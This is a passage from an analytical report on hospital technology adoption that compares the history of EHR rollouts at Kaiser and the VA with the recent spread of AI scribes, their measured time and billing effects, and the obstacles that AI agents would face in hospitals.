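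The staff survey came two years after the switch, so people at clinics where the switch had gone well may have remembered more consultation than there was. Booking software is also simpler than the software clinicians use on wards. Even with a detailed agreement, involvement was uneven, since only about 40% of staff said super-users had been important to them.

Kaiser has since negotiated over AI too, reaching an agreement with the Alliance of Health Care Unions in 2025. MIT Sloan's *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI in Healthcare* describes it as the first comprehensive agreement of its kind at a major healthcare employer. A national task force with five members from each side discusses planned AI projects, arranges training and makes recommendations (MIT Sloan, 2026). Consultation may delay a launch, but Litwin's results suggest that the gains afterwards can be larger.

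### Liability and monitoring

In the English programme, staff had to finish their own reading of a scan before they looked at the AI's, and their judgement took precedence. Some senior clinicians still asked who would be accountable if everyone missed a disease, and the training sessions did not cover this. Keeping a person responsible also limits the time the AI can save, because looking at its result adds a step to each reading. Any gain in speed has to come from elsewhere, such as moving urgent scans to the front of the queue.

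The programme also required trusts to report data on the AI's effects, once before launch and then every six months. Seven of the ten networks had trouble supplying the data quickly, because many of the figures came from separate systems that the trusts could not link automatically. A hospital that cannot measure its performance before the AI arrives will struggle to show a benefit later, even if there is one.

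### Replacing the VA's record system

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has run into nearly all of these problems in one project. Its own record system, VistA, is more than 30 years old. VA had abandoned three attempts to modernise it since 2001, according to *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization* (Harris, 2026), testimony from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. In 2017 VA decided to buy the commercial system that the Defense Department was installing, which Oracle now owns.

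The first hospital, in Spokane, Washington, switched to VA's new electronic health record in October 2020, and four more sites followed in 2022. Users reported problems with patient safety and reliability. In April 2023 VA halted the rollout, except at one site near Chicago that it shares with the military. By February 2025 VA had made more than 1,500 changes to the system's configuration but still had about 1,800 complex requests outstanding, according to GAO's *Electronic Health Record Modernization*.

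VA resumed installing its new electronic health record system in 2026 and brought 13 sites live in six months, compared with six between October 2020 and March 2024, according to GAO's 18 November testimony to the Senate, *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*. That makes 19 of about 170 sites, or 11%, nine years after VA decided to buy the system. VA plans 26 more in 2027 and aims to finish by 2031, which would require about 31 a year from 2028.

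News reports quote both the ceiling on the vendor's contract and the larger cost of the whole programme, which includes VA's own spending. The ceiling has risen from about $10 billion in 2018 to about $27 billion. VA once estimated the cost of the whole programme at $16.1 billion, according to GAO, and an independent team put it at $49.8 billion in 2022. VA's own figure was about $48 billion in September 2026 (Oliverio, *VA Said Electronic Health Record Modernization Would Cost $10 Billion*). By November it was $56.5 billion, and auditors were still waiting for the records behind it (Oliverio 2026, *VA raised Oracle's contract cap to $27B*).

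*Lawmakers press Oracle CEO on ballooning VA EHR modernization costs* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Oracle's chief executive, Mike Sicilia, attributes the higher ceiling to a wider scope of work. In 2022 he said the company was prepared to bear cost overruns. But only $5.85 billion of the $13.84 billion that VA had committed by early 2025 was for Oracle's EHR contract. The other 58% was for computers and networks, programme management, and VA's own health and IT staff and services, so a forecaster who budgets only for the software would miss more than half of the cost.

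VA checks whether each new site is doing about as well as it did before the switch, using 15 "return to normal" measures such as the number of surgeries and the flow of patients through the emergency department. The four Michigan sites that went first in 2026 generally met their targets, but VA has not finished surveying users. Some employees say they completed the training without feeling confident in the system, and some new staff reportedly could not document care for two to four weeks. As of August, VA had not arranged the independent test under working conditions that GAO recommended in 2023.

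The VA is a severe case for forecasting AI, because a new record system changes almost every job in a hospital at once and replaces software that staff already know, while an AI that drafts notes changes one task. But VA hospitals run on a government budget, so fee-for-service payment cannot explain the delays.

### Why the same software helps some hospitals and not others

Research published in 2014 suggests that management accounts for much of the difference. The researchers interviewed managers, mostly in heart units, and scored each hospital from 1 to 5 on how it standardised care, tracked performance, set targets and managed staff. They compared the scores of 191 US hospitals with Medicare records for heart attack patients. On average, having an EHR had no detectable effect on deaths, length of stay or payments.

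The average combines opposite effects in poorly managed and well-managed hospitals. The model predicts that patients in a poorly managed hospital, with a score of 2, stay 6.9 days with an EHR and 5.0 without one. For a well-managed hospital, with a score of 4, it predicts 3.7 days with an EHR and 4.7 without. The EHR starts to shorten stays at a score of about 3.3. The average score was 3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.55, so if scores follow a bell curve, roughly 30% of hospitals are above that threshold.

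These numbers are uncertain because only about 23 of the 191 hospitals had an EHR. An effect of one or two days is also surprisingly large for heart attacks, which McCullough and colleagues had used as a control, reasoning that better records hardly affect their treatment. Well-managed hospitals may also employ more skilled staff. Still, the pattern matches the finding by Dranove and colleagues that costs fell only where IT skills were plentiful. A forecaster would do better to estimate the share of adopters that gain than to apply one average gain to all of them.

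### How much a faster task speeds up the day

Even in a well-managed hospital, the gain from a tool depends on how much of the work it affects. If a tool does a share *s* of the work *k* times as fast, the work as a whole speeds up by

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. The denominator is the new working time as a fraction of the old. It adds the time for work the tool doesn't affect, 1 − *s*, to the time for work it speeds up, *s*/*k*.

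Suppose a physician sees 20 patients in a ten-hour day and spends a third of it writing notes. Each patient takes 30 minutes, including ten for the note. An ambient scribe, which is AI that listens to the consultation and drafts the note, cuts the ten minutes to five. Each patient now takes 25 minutes, a speed-up of 1/(2/3 + 1/6) = 1.2. The table shows the speed-up for other values.

| Share of work affected | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | No time at all |
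|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| One third | 1.2 | 1.43 | 1.5 |
| Two thirds | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3 |

The speed-up changes along a row as the AI gets better and down a column as the tool handles more kinds of work. For a tool that only writes notes, the speed-up can never exceed 1.5, and in practice it will be lower as long as someone has to check the notes. If the AI drafts a note instantly but the physician needs five minutes to correct it, *k* stays at 2 however fast the model becomes.

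The physician now finishes the same work in 8 hours and 20 minutes, and someone has to decide how to use the 100 minutes saved. She could see four more patients, if the clinic has the rooms, nurses and demand. Under fee for service, the extra visits would earn the clinic more and cost insurers more. She could instead spend five more minutes with each of her 20 patients, which might improve their care but would leave output unchanged.

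She could instead go home earlier. If she used to finish her notes at home in the evening, the clinic's records might show no change in hours or visits, even though the tool had made her job much more bearable. If a quarter of the saved time goes into visits, she can see one more patient a day, and output rises by 5% instead of 20%. A forecast of output therefore needs the share of saved time that goes into visits, as well as *s* and *k*.

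### Redesigning the rest of the work

The formula treats the remaining work as fixed, which is the main objection to using it for long-range forecasts. Once one step is much faster, managers have a reason to reorganise the steps around it, and some of those steps may disappear. If redesign removes a share *r* of the work that the tool doesn't touch, the formula becomes

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *s*)(1 − *r*) + *s*/*k*)

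For the physician, removing a quarter of her other work raises the speed-up from 1.2 to 1.5, the same as if her notes took no time.

Under Kaiser's old booking system, the person who answered the phone could settle only about 40% of requests, because physicians' calendars showed large blocks of time as unavailable. Other callers went to a medical assistant, who could override the calendar but was often busy with a patient. Callers who left a message and later rang back had to start again. One booking could take four or five contacts with these better-paid assistants. The new software showed the person answering the phone an up-to-date calendar, so they could complete more bookings themselves. Much of the expected saving came from removing the hand-offs, which a faster version of the old system would have kept.

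VA's recent progress supports the objection on a larger scale. VA relied on standardised procedures and workflows in its 2026 installations and brought sites live about 15 times as fast as before, although the earlier period included almost a year of the pause. A forecast based on the pace from 2020 to 2024 would have been one new site every seven months.

However, redesign is also slow, partly because it depends on managers and experienced clinicians whose time is already scarce. VA stopped installations for three years to make improvements, and Mark Takano, the senior Democrat on the House veterans' committee, said employees at the new sites still reported many of the problems found at the first six. A forecaster can allow for this delay by starting *r* at zero and raising it over several years, since VA took five and a half years to get from its first site to the first of the faster installations.

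## Checking the estimates against hospital AI since 2023

US hospitals have now used generative AI for about three years, long enough to test two estimates based on the history of EHRs. The first was that, without a subsidy, half of the hospitals lacking a new system would sign up for it in five to seven years. Hospitals took up ambient scribes in less than half that time. The second was that payers would save little or nothing in the first five years, and so far they show no sign of saving money.

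### Who uses what

Most of the adoption figures come from the American Hospital Association survey that also tracked EHRs. ONC used the 2023 and 2024 rounds to measure adoption of predictive AI, which estimates things like a patient's risk of sepsis. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) measured adoption of generative AI in the 2024 round. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) covered both kinds in the 2025 round.

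*Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (Yang and Graetz, 2026) instead used installation records from Epic, the largest EHR vendor. *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* (Garewal, 2026) reports the results of an American Medical Association survey of 1,692 physicians in early 2026.

| What counts as adoption | Source | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
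| Predictive AI inside the EHR, including older statistical scores | ONC | 66% of hospitals, 2023 | 71%, 2024 |
| Predictive AI used for billing | ONC | 36% of hospitals with predictive AI, 2023 | 61%, 2024 |
| Generative AI inside the EHR | Everson and colleagues; Richwine and colleagues | 31.5% of hospitals, 2024 | 61%, 2025 |
| Generative AI inside or outside the EHR | Richwine and colleagues | no figure | 77% of hospitals, 2025 |
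| Any use of ambient scribes | Richwine and colleagues | no figure | 73% of hospitals, 2025 |
| A scribe installed, or being installed, somewhere in the hospital's health system | Yang and Graetz | no figure | 62.6% of hospitals using Epic, June 2025 |
| A doctor's own use of AI at work | American Medical Association, in Garewal | 38% of doctors, 2023 | 81%, 2026 |

The billing figures count only hospitals that use predictive AI, so the share among all hospitals is lower. That share rose from about 24% to 43% in one year, which is still fast. Use of predictive AI is also very uneven. In 2024, 86% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems used it, compared with 37% of independent hospitals.

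Richwine and colleagues write that hospitals' use of generative AI more than doubled in a year, from 32% in 2024 to 77%. But only the 77% includes tools that run outside the EHR. With the same definition for both years, the share of hospitals using generative AI rose from 31.5% to 61%. Hospitals' plans in 2024 had implied about 56%.

Survey results from different years may not be comparable even when the definitions match. The reported share of hospitals with predictive AI inside the EHR fell from 71% in 2024 to 57% in 2025. Few hospitals are likely to have switched it off, so the drop probably reflects changes in the question wording and in how "don't know" answers were handled. An error of that size in the generative AI figures would account for only part of their rise.

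The physician survey uses a very loose definition that counts any professional use, and the average respondent reported 2.3 uses. News reports can loosen a definition further. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026) reports that 75% of 120 health systems use at least one AI application, up from 59% in 2025. Garewal describes the same 75% as having an AI tool or planning to get one.

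### Years to half of hospitals

To compare AI with EHRs, we have to measure the time from the first usable product until half of hospitals have it. For generative AI, the natural start is ChatGPT's release in November 2022. For AI scribes, it is June 2023, when the first of the five academic centres studied in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) gave them to clinicians. For EHRs, it is 1971, the year of Technicon's contract with El Camino.

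| Technology | Measure | Half of hospitals reached | Years from first usable product |
|---|---|---|---|
| EHR | A contract for order entry or physicians' notes | about 2008 | 37 |
| EHR | Ten functions in at least one unit | 2012–13 | 41 or 42 |
| Generative AI | Any use inside the EHR | early 2025 | just over 2 |
| Ambient scribe | Installed or being installed, Epic hospitals only | by June 2025 | 2 at most |

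The start dates make AI's spread look a little faster relative to that of EHRs. Companies sold weaker AI scribes before large language models existed, and counting from those would add a few years to AI's lag. Counting EHRs from HITECH instead of 1971 shortens their lag to about three and a half years, during which adoption was subsidised.

Comparing annual rates avoids the problem of start dates. Of the hospitals without generative AI in their EHR in 2024, about 43% added it within a year (29.5 of 68.5 percentage points). The annual rate for EHR contracts was 9.6% to 14% without a subsidy and about 24% in the first years of HITECH. The estimate of five to seven years was therefore much too long for this kind of AI. It fits predictive AI better. Hospitals have had some form of predictive AI for decades, but most independent hospitals still didn't use it in 2024.

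All of these AI measures are yes-or-no answers, and adoption looks lower when it is counted by clinician. Rotenstein and colleagues collected data on 8,581 clinicians at the five centres up to August 2025. Only 1,809 had access to an AI scribe, and 577, or about 7% of the total, were known to use it for at least half of their visits. The true figure is somewhat higher because the software did not record use for 452 of those with access. Most of the clinicians without access worked at one centre, Mass General Brigham, so the average understates adoption at the other four. Still, a forecaster could correctly count all five centres as adopters even though most of their clinicians had no access to a scribe.

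### What scribes save

The first randomised trial of ambient AI scribes ran at UCLA from November 2024 to January 2025. Lukac and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to use one of two scribes, Nabla or Microsoft's DAX Copilot, or to work as usual. Nabla cut the time physicians spent writing notes by 9.5% relative to the control group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). DAX Copilot made no significant difference.

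Physicians used the scribes in only about 30% of visits with Nabla and 34% with DAX. If all of Nabla's saving came from the visits where physicians used it, the tool cut the time spent on those notes by about a third (9.5/29.5). The average effect could therefore grow with wider use, unless physicians had already picked the visits where the tool helps most.

Both scribes seemed to make the work less tiring. On a 400-point scale of task load, scores fell by 40 points with DAX and 32 with Nabla, though the interval for Nabla just includes zero. DAX did at least as well as Nabla on this measure even though it didn't save time, perhaps because physicians value not having to type and listen at once. They also knew which group they were in, which could have affected their answers. Physicians reported clinically significant mistakes in the drafts "occasionally".

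Rethinking Clinical Trials describes a 24-week trial of an ambient AI scribe with 66 clinicians at the University of Wisconsin's health system. The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which everyone eventually gets the tool but the start times are random. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that documentation time fell by 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) a day. Exhaustion also fell, but the rise in professional fulfilment was not statistically significant. Afshar and Baumann (2026) state in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* that the vendor did not fund any of the research. *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States* reports that a randomised crossover trial of two scribes also found less burnout and shorter note times.

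The study of five centres is much larger but not randomised, and at four of them clinicians chose whether to have a scribe. Adopters spent an estimated 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation per eight hours of scheduled patient care (difference-in-differences), a fall of about 10%. Their total time in the EHR fell by only 13.4 minutes, so some of the saved time went into other EHR work, such as checking notes or answering messages. After-hours work did not change significantly.

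Adopters also saw 0.49 more patients a week than they otherwise would have, an increase of 1.7%. Visits declined in both groups over the period, but less among adopters. The 16 minutes they saved is 3.3% of an eight-hour day, so by a rough estimate about half of that time went into visits. Clinicians who used the scribe for at least half of their visits saved 27 minutes and saw one more patient a week, though the clinicians it helped most were probably also the ones who kept using it.

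Studies without a control group report larger effects. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, which followed 263 clinicians in six health systems, burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. Some of that drop may reflect relief at being offered help. By contrast, the review *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* rates the evidence for time savings as low-certainty. Its pooled estimate is a fall of 0.24 standard deviations, with an interval from a fall of 1.10 to a rise of 0.61.

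### Who pays for the extra work

In *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets* (2024), Jain, Cheatham and colleagues predicted that hospitals would justify buying AI scribes by recovering the cost indirectly, through lower staff turnover, extra visits or fuller documentation for billing. Each user's licence is a new cost, and no insurer pays for it as medical care.

The clearest evidence on billing comes from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) compared 698 physicians who adopted scribes with 867 who did not, over nearly 1.2 million visits. According to UCSF, adopters saw 2.8% more patients and billed 5.8% more relative value units, Medicare's measure of how much work a service involves. The extra units are worth about $3,044 a year per physician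 at Medicare rates.

Physicians earned about 2.9% more units per visit (1.058/1.028), so extra patients explain roughly half of the added billing. The rest could be additional care, more complete records of care that physicians were already giving, or inflated coding. Holmgren says the study can't determine whether the gain came from more services or from changes in coding.

The five-centre study found a smaller effect of $167 a month per adopter, or about $2,000 a year. Adopters had roughly two extra visits a month, so the gain was $79 per extra visit. That is about the price of a routine visit, so the extra visits could account for the whole gain. The study counted only office-visit fees. Its results also overlap with the UCSF results, since UCSF supplied 552 of its 1,809 adopters.

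Agha's estimate that EHRs raised billed charges by 1.3% is therefore not obviously too high for AI scribes, and it may be too low for physicians' fees at clinics that adopt them.

Insurers had not visibly pushed back at UCSF, where they refused the same proportion of claims from adopters as from other physicians. But refusal rates don't show whether insurers paid for a cheaper category of visit than the physician billed, audited a clinic, or offered lower rates in the next contract. The study also ended in April 2025, which gave insurers little time to notice a change.

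Vendors of AI scribes, who earlier stressed saving doctors time, have meanwhile moved towards billing. *Policy brief: ambient AI scribes and the coding arms race* cites a July 2025 announcement by Ambience Healthcare that its product "drives revenue-cycle performance". Another company, Doximity, gives away a basic scribe, so paid products have to compete on other features, such as notes that support higher-paying codes. Hospitals are also preparing for disputes with insurers, and Garewal cites a survey in which 45% of health systems used AI to work on denied claims.

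### Why scribes spread so fast

Physicians who change their habits to use an AI scribe benefit directly, because it takes work off them. At El Camino, physicians had to take on work that nurses had done. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, an account of the Cleveland Clinic's rollout, attributes the rapid uptake largely to demand from clinicians. In Canada, doctors downloaded an app themselves, often before their IT department knew, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Change management* (2026). By the end of 2025, 28% of Canadian physicians had adopted an AI scribe.

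Scribes also change few roles. A physician still sees the patient, checks the note and signs it. Nobody has to hand work to a colleague or start instructing a superior, as Duke's nurses did with Sepsis Watch.

No other organisation has to be ready, either, though the 2025 hospital survey suggests this matters less than it seems. Only 30% of hospitals used generative AI to prepare prior authorisations and 26% to summarise records when a patient arrives from another provider, both of which involve outsiders. But only 33% used it to summarise a chart for the next nursing shift, which involves no one outside the hospital. The difference may be that a physician can catch mistakes in a scribe's note because she was in the room, while a nurse starting a shift has to trust a summary of events she did not see.

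Finally, the scribe's draft goes into an EHR the hospital already has. All five centres in the study by Rotenstein and colleagues used Epic. In the 2025 survey, hospitals with Epic were about 20 percentage points more likely to use generative AI than otherwise similar hospitals with another vendor. The scribe needs little of the structured data that predictive models depend on. This probably helps explain why small, remote critical access hospitals trailed others by 8 percentage points in predictive AI use, after adjusting for other differences, but did not trail significantly in generative AI.

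These conditions also limit how well the scribe's rate of adoption predicts that of other uses of AI. A tool that moves work between departments or needs an insurer's cooperation has none of the first three advantages.

### Wachter's two books

Bob Wachter has written books about both EHRs and generative AI. Canadian Healthcare Technology describes the first, *The Digital Doctor* (2015), as deeply ambivalent about EHRs, which had greatly increased the time physicians spent on documentation. The same article calls the second, *A Giant Leap* (2026), a striking reversal. Wachter now sees generative AI as a corrective to the EHR era, and his main example is the AI scribe, which went "from not-ready-for-prime-time to something every doctor wanted".

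His change of mind is some evidence, since he had no history of excusing bad hospital software. But it is mostly a judgement about doctors' working lives and the speed of adoption, and it is compatible with small effects on cost. Part of the benefit of AI scribes may also come from repairing damage that EHRs did, so a forecaster who credits AI with the full time saving should not also assume that EHRs had already proved worthwhile.

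The article puts the time clinicians save at five to 15 hours a week, much higher than the measurements. At the five-centre rate, a clinician with 40 scheduled patient hours would save about 80 minutes.

### Fast installation, small gains

Hospitals may be repeating their experience with EHRs at a higher speed. They have installed the software, but most clinicians use it lightly or not at all, output has barely moved and bills have gone up. Some of the speed may have come from skipping checks. Among hospitals with predictive AI in 2024, 61% of those that consistently did only one of three kinds of local check on it were already using generative AI, compared with 40% of those that did all three. The hospitals that did all three were more likely to be still planning to start using generative AI.

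The evidence on output and spending fits that reading. Visits rose by only 1.7%, and no scribe study here shows a payer spending less. These studies give no reason to assume that adopters realise more than a quarter of the potential savings.

The history of hospital IT fits the timing of benefits much less well. After adopting an advanced EHR, hospitals had higher costs for three years, even in favourable places. AI scribes reduced note time and exhaustion within weeks, and none of these studies found an early loss of output. This is probably because adopters had little to reorganise. Schedules, staffing and visit lengths stayed the same, which would also explain why the gain is small. Larger gains would require changing these, and the longer EHR lag may then apply again.

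The studies also measured products sold between 2023 and 2025, and newer scribes may draft better notes. Better drafts would help most in the visits where physicians now ignore the tool, which were about two thirds of visits at UCLA.

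## Whether AI agents avoid these delays

If hospitals have to reorganise their work to get larger gains from AI, they may face another long delay like the one with EHRs. Some forecasters think AI agents will avoid this delay because a capable enough agent could adapt to the hospital, as a new employee does, whereas people had to adapt to an EHR.

### Hiring instead of installing

Podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that AI with human-like abilities would be much easier to bring into a company than a new employee. It could read the company's messages and shared files in minutes and pick up whatever other copies had already learned there. Hiring people is also risky, because employers struggle to tell good candidates from bad ones and a bad hire is expensive. But a company that had tested one copy of a model could start a hundred more with the same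 abilities.

Patel quotes Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who asks how "highly-skilled, experienced, and entrepreneurial immigrant humans" manage to join an economy immediately. Nobody builds them an interface or redesigns an industry around them. Byrnes expects the same of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do what ambitious adults do, including founding and running companies. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called the office version of this idea a "drop-in remote worker". Such an agent would get a login, use the same software as everyone else and take assignments from a manager.

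If this is right, the hospital record supports fast adoption, because agents could supply the expertise that many hospitals lacked when they adopted EHRs.

Patel also thinks the models available at the end of 2025 lacked the abilities needed to replace knowledge workers. He reasons that these workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so companies would pay trillions for a real substitute, but they were paying a tiny fraction of that. He dismisses the usual explanation, that technology takes time to spread, as "cope".

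Patel means the ability to learn on the job. He describes a dinner at which a biologist doubted that AI would soon help her decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel argues that a human assistant doesn't need a custom training programme for one laboratory's slides and then another for the next small task. He thinks AI may need another five to ten years to learn on the job as well as people do.

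Patel does not expect today's agents to spread quickly, and neither do Narayanan and Kapoor, so slow adoption in 2026 is consistent with both views. Patel disagrees with them about what will happen once the models are good enough.

### Limits that a better model leaves in place

Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system, so a model can't overcome them by improving its own design. They also argue that these limits should exist. Their examples from medicine are malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation, which all discourage doctors from handing decisions to a chatbot.

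They also point out that OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to adapt its models to their work. Patel notes that AI companies pay to train models on particular office skills, such as building financial models in Excel. This evidence suggests both sides agree that agents could not yet adapt to a job on their own.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that in law and scientific research, AI's productivity gains feed arms races that produce little of value to society. The same could happen in hospital billing, with hospitals using AI to justify higher payments and insurers using it to refuse them.

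However, limits outside the technology can still change. In March 2020, Medicare lifted most of its telehealth restrictions within weeks because the pandemic had made them very harmful. If AI becomes good enough that restricting it causes many deaths or costs a lot of money, legislators and insurers will have a stronger reason to change the rules. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for the years before that pressure builds.

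### How a hospital takes on a doctor

Hospitals employ many immigrants, so they offer a direct test of Byrnes's comparison. A surgeon who trained in India and has operated there for fifteen years usually has to pass the American licensing exams and complete a US residency before she can practise in the United States. In general surgery, the residency takes at least five years. A state then has to license her. The hospital checks her training and malpractice record, a committee decides which procedures she may perform, and colleagues review her first cases. Insurers have to enrol her before they will pay for her work.

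A person with all the abilities that Patel finds missing in AI can therefore wait six years or more to enter an operating theatre. Her slow uptake is not evidence that she lacks ability. Since 2023, Tennessee and several other states have passed laws that let some experienced foreign doctors skip the residency and begin under supervision. The states did this because they were short of doctors, not because the doctors' skills had changed.

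The comparison works much better for jobs that need no licence. A billing clerk needs a background check, a login and some training, and hospitals already give logins to contractors in other cities or countries who code bills. An agent that could do this work as well as a contractor might start about as quickly. For each task, a forecaster can ask how long a hospital would take to let a competent person from outside do it.

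The analogy also understates one advantage of AI. Every foreign surgeon has to go through the process separately, whereas a hospital could approve a model once and run thousands of copies. But models change often. If a hospital takes six months to review each version and the developer releases a new one every four months, the version in use is always between six and ten months old.

### Nine obstacles

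The table shows what a capable agent would do to each obstacle that slowed earlier hospital software, and who controls what remains.

| Obstacle | Effect of a capable agent | Who controls what remains |
|---|---|---|
| Interfaces | Shrinks it | EHR vendors |
| Integration code | Removes most of it | Hospital IT departments |
| Data format | Removes most of it | Whoever checks the extracted data |
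| Training | Shrinks it, but adds supervision | Hospital managers |
| Permission | Leaves it | Hospital committees, other record holders |
| Liability | Leaves it | Courts and legislators |
| Payment | Leaves it | Medicare and private insurers |
| Licensing | Leaves it | States |
| Physical care | Leaves it for now | Makers of robots |

Hospital software makes only some of its functions available to other programs. Deans (2026), in *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027*, reports a debate about this at a November conference. Brendan Keeler, of the consultancy HTD Health, said that software that uses the screen as a clerk does can sometimes do more of a task than an official connection allows. Seth Howard, Epic's head of research and development, replied that direct connections are faster and cheaper to run. If both are right, a missing connection will slow agents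 down but seldom stop them. But an agent still needs a login, and the hospital decides whether to give it one.

Agents can write much of the code that joins two systems. In England's chest-scan programme, engineers often had to connect the same product separately at each trust, a job an agent could take over. But agents also make code cheaper for the companies that already dominate the market. Nor have agents made whole projects simple. Hughes (2026), in *Healthcare struggles to scale AI past pilot stage*, reports that Aashima Gupta of Google Cloud sees unpredictable costs and growing technical complexity as threats to expanding AI beyond pilots.

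Data format is the obstacle closest to being solved. Language models can already turn a faxed letter into labelled fields, though someone still has to check the doses.

Staff can instruct an agent in ordinary language, so they need less software training. But someone has to teach the agent the hospital's habits, such as which ward takes which patients, and Patel thinks models are bad at that kind of learning. Staff also get new work when a hospital adds AI to its existing procedures, including coordination, exception handling and oversight. McHugh and Higley (2026), in *Four Digital Transformation Lessons for Healthcare Agentic AI*, borrow the term "translation debt" for this work.

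Suppose a clerk spends ten minutes on each of 100 requests, or 1,000 minutes in all. An agent then handles every request, but the clerk spends two minutes checking each result and twenty minutes fixing each of the ten that are wrong. That takes 400 minutes, so the hospital saves only 60% of the clerk's time.

Prior authorisation provides some of the best evidence that agents can get round an obstacle without removing it. Becker's Hospital Review's *Healthcare AI agents, explained* reports that MUSC Health, in South Carolina, uses agents from the company Notable to complete 40% of its prior authorisations without human involvement. Work that often took about 30 minutes now takes about one minute. Family physicians saved almost no effort when software only connected them to insurers, but MUSC's agents do the work needed to meet the insurers' requirements. If staff still spend 30 minutes on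 each of the other requests, MUSC saves at most 40% of the time they spent on prior authorisations, and less if the agents take the easy cases. Insurers could also start asking for more evidence once hospitals can supply it easily.

The need for permission is much harder for an agent to avoid. BJC and Washington University in St. Louis use Epic's AI to draft replies to patients' messages, and their clinicians receive more than five million of these messages a year. A clinician must approve every reply, and a manager quoted by WashU IT said there is "no automation without clinician approval". If the AI drafted an answer to every message and each check took half a minute, the checks would take about 42,000 hours a year, the work of some 20 full-time clinicians. Better drafts would not reduce that time unless the approval rule changed. Bruce (2026) reports in *The AI tools health systems still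 won't deploy* that technology chiefs at Mass General Brigham, Reid Health and other systems say they still refuse to deploy AI for some uses.

Liability is one reason for such rules. HCN's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT for Clinicians with New Healthcare-Focused Capabilities* notes that OpenAI leaves both liability and the final decision with the clinician. OpenAI had physicians rate its model's answers in 27 uses of patient records, including summaries for handing a patient over to a colleague. They rated 99.1% of answers safe; the remainder is about 39 of the 4,363 ratings. A doctor who remains responsible for the nine answers in a thousand that may not be safe has to check all thousand, because she cannot tell in advance which they are. If a vendor or insurer accepted the liability, she could stop checking, so such a contract could save more time than a better model.

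Agents don't change how insurers pay either. A clinic paid by the visit loses money when an agent answers a question that would have brought the patient in. Agents that cut the clinic's own costs avoid this problem, so they should spread first. For example, Epic's patient-facing AI reduced billing-related customer service messages by 58% at Rush University Medical Center, according to HIT Consultant (2026).

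Licensing rules decide who may diagnose and prescribe, and only the states can change them. The woman with pneumonia still needs somebody to draw her blood and help her out of bed. Patel thinks AI that learned as people do would largely solve robotics too, because people can operate today's robots remotely after very little practice. Hospitals would still need to buy the robots and prove them safe around frail patients.

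The five obstacles that agents don't remove matter less for office work than for treatment. A hospital can let an agent chase an unpaid bill without a new law, but an agent that chooses an antibiotic faces obstacles of permission, liability and licensing.

### Inside the existing software

Agents can reach patients by working inside the hospital's software, by serving patients or individual clinicians without the hospital's involvement, or by powering new companies that replace the hospital for some kinds of care. Each route avoids different obstacles, so a forecaster needs to estimate a separate adoption lag for each.

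The route through existing software depends heavily on Epic. In September 2026 OpenAI connected ChatGPT for Healthcare, its product for hospitals, to Epic's records. A clinician can ask what has changed since a patient's last visit and get a summary with references to the chart. OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) tells customers to ask their administrator to turn on the link and says individual accounts cannot use it. According to OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex*, the link is read-only, so ChatGPT cannot update a record, order a test or message a patient. It also cannot open a chart that the clinician could not already open.

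That is far less access than a new employee gets. With it, ChatGPT can prepare a physician for an appointment but can't carry out her decisions.

Epic's own agents have more freedom. In October the company launched Connectors, which lets its agents look up information and perform tasks in other companies' applications (Landi, 2026, *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*). Epic plans to let outside agents connect to its software in 2027 through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking AI applications to data and tools. Antonia Papajani, who manages Epic's relations with other companies, did not say which month this would start or which functions it would cover. If outside agents can read data but not place orders, they will gain little that ChatGPT doesn't already have.

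Howard said at the same conference that patients and health systems decide which applications connect to their information, and that Epic "can't be the gatekeepers of every application". Papajani added that developers can use Epic's public interfaces without its approval. Keeler acknowledged that Epic had improved its support for developers but said some still worried about the intellectual-property terms.

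Even if Epic blocks nobody, hospitals have reasons to prefer its agents. They already have a contract with Epic, and its software holds their data. In *'This isn't just hype'* (Becker's Hospital Review), a technology executive whose health system is switching to Epic said that built-in AI means "you don't really need as many third-party applications". According to *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying* (Bruce, 2026), technology chiefs are also dropping AI tools they had bought, some because Epic now offers the same thing and some because patients ignored them. The tools they regret buying include a virtual navigator at Baptist Health and cameras at Renown that use AI to help prevent falls.

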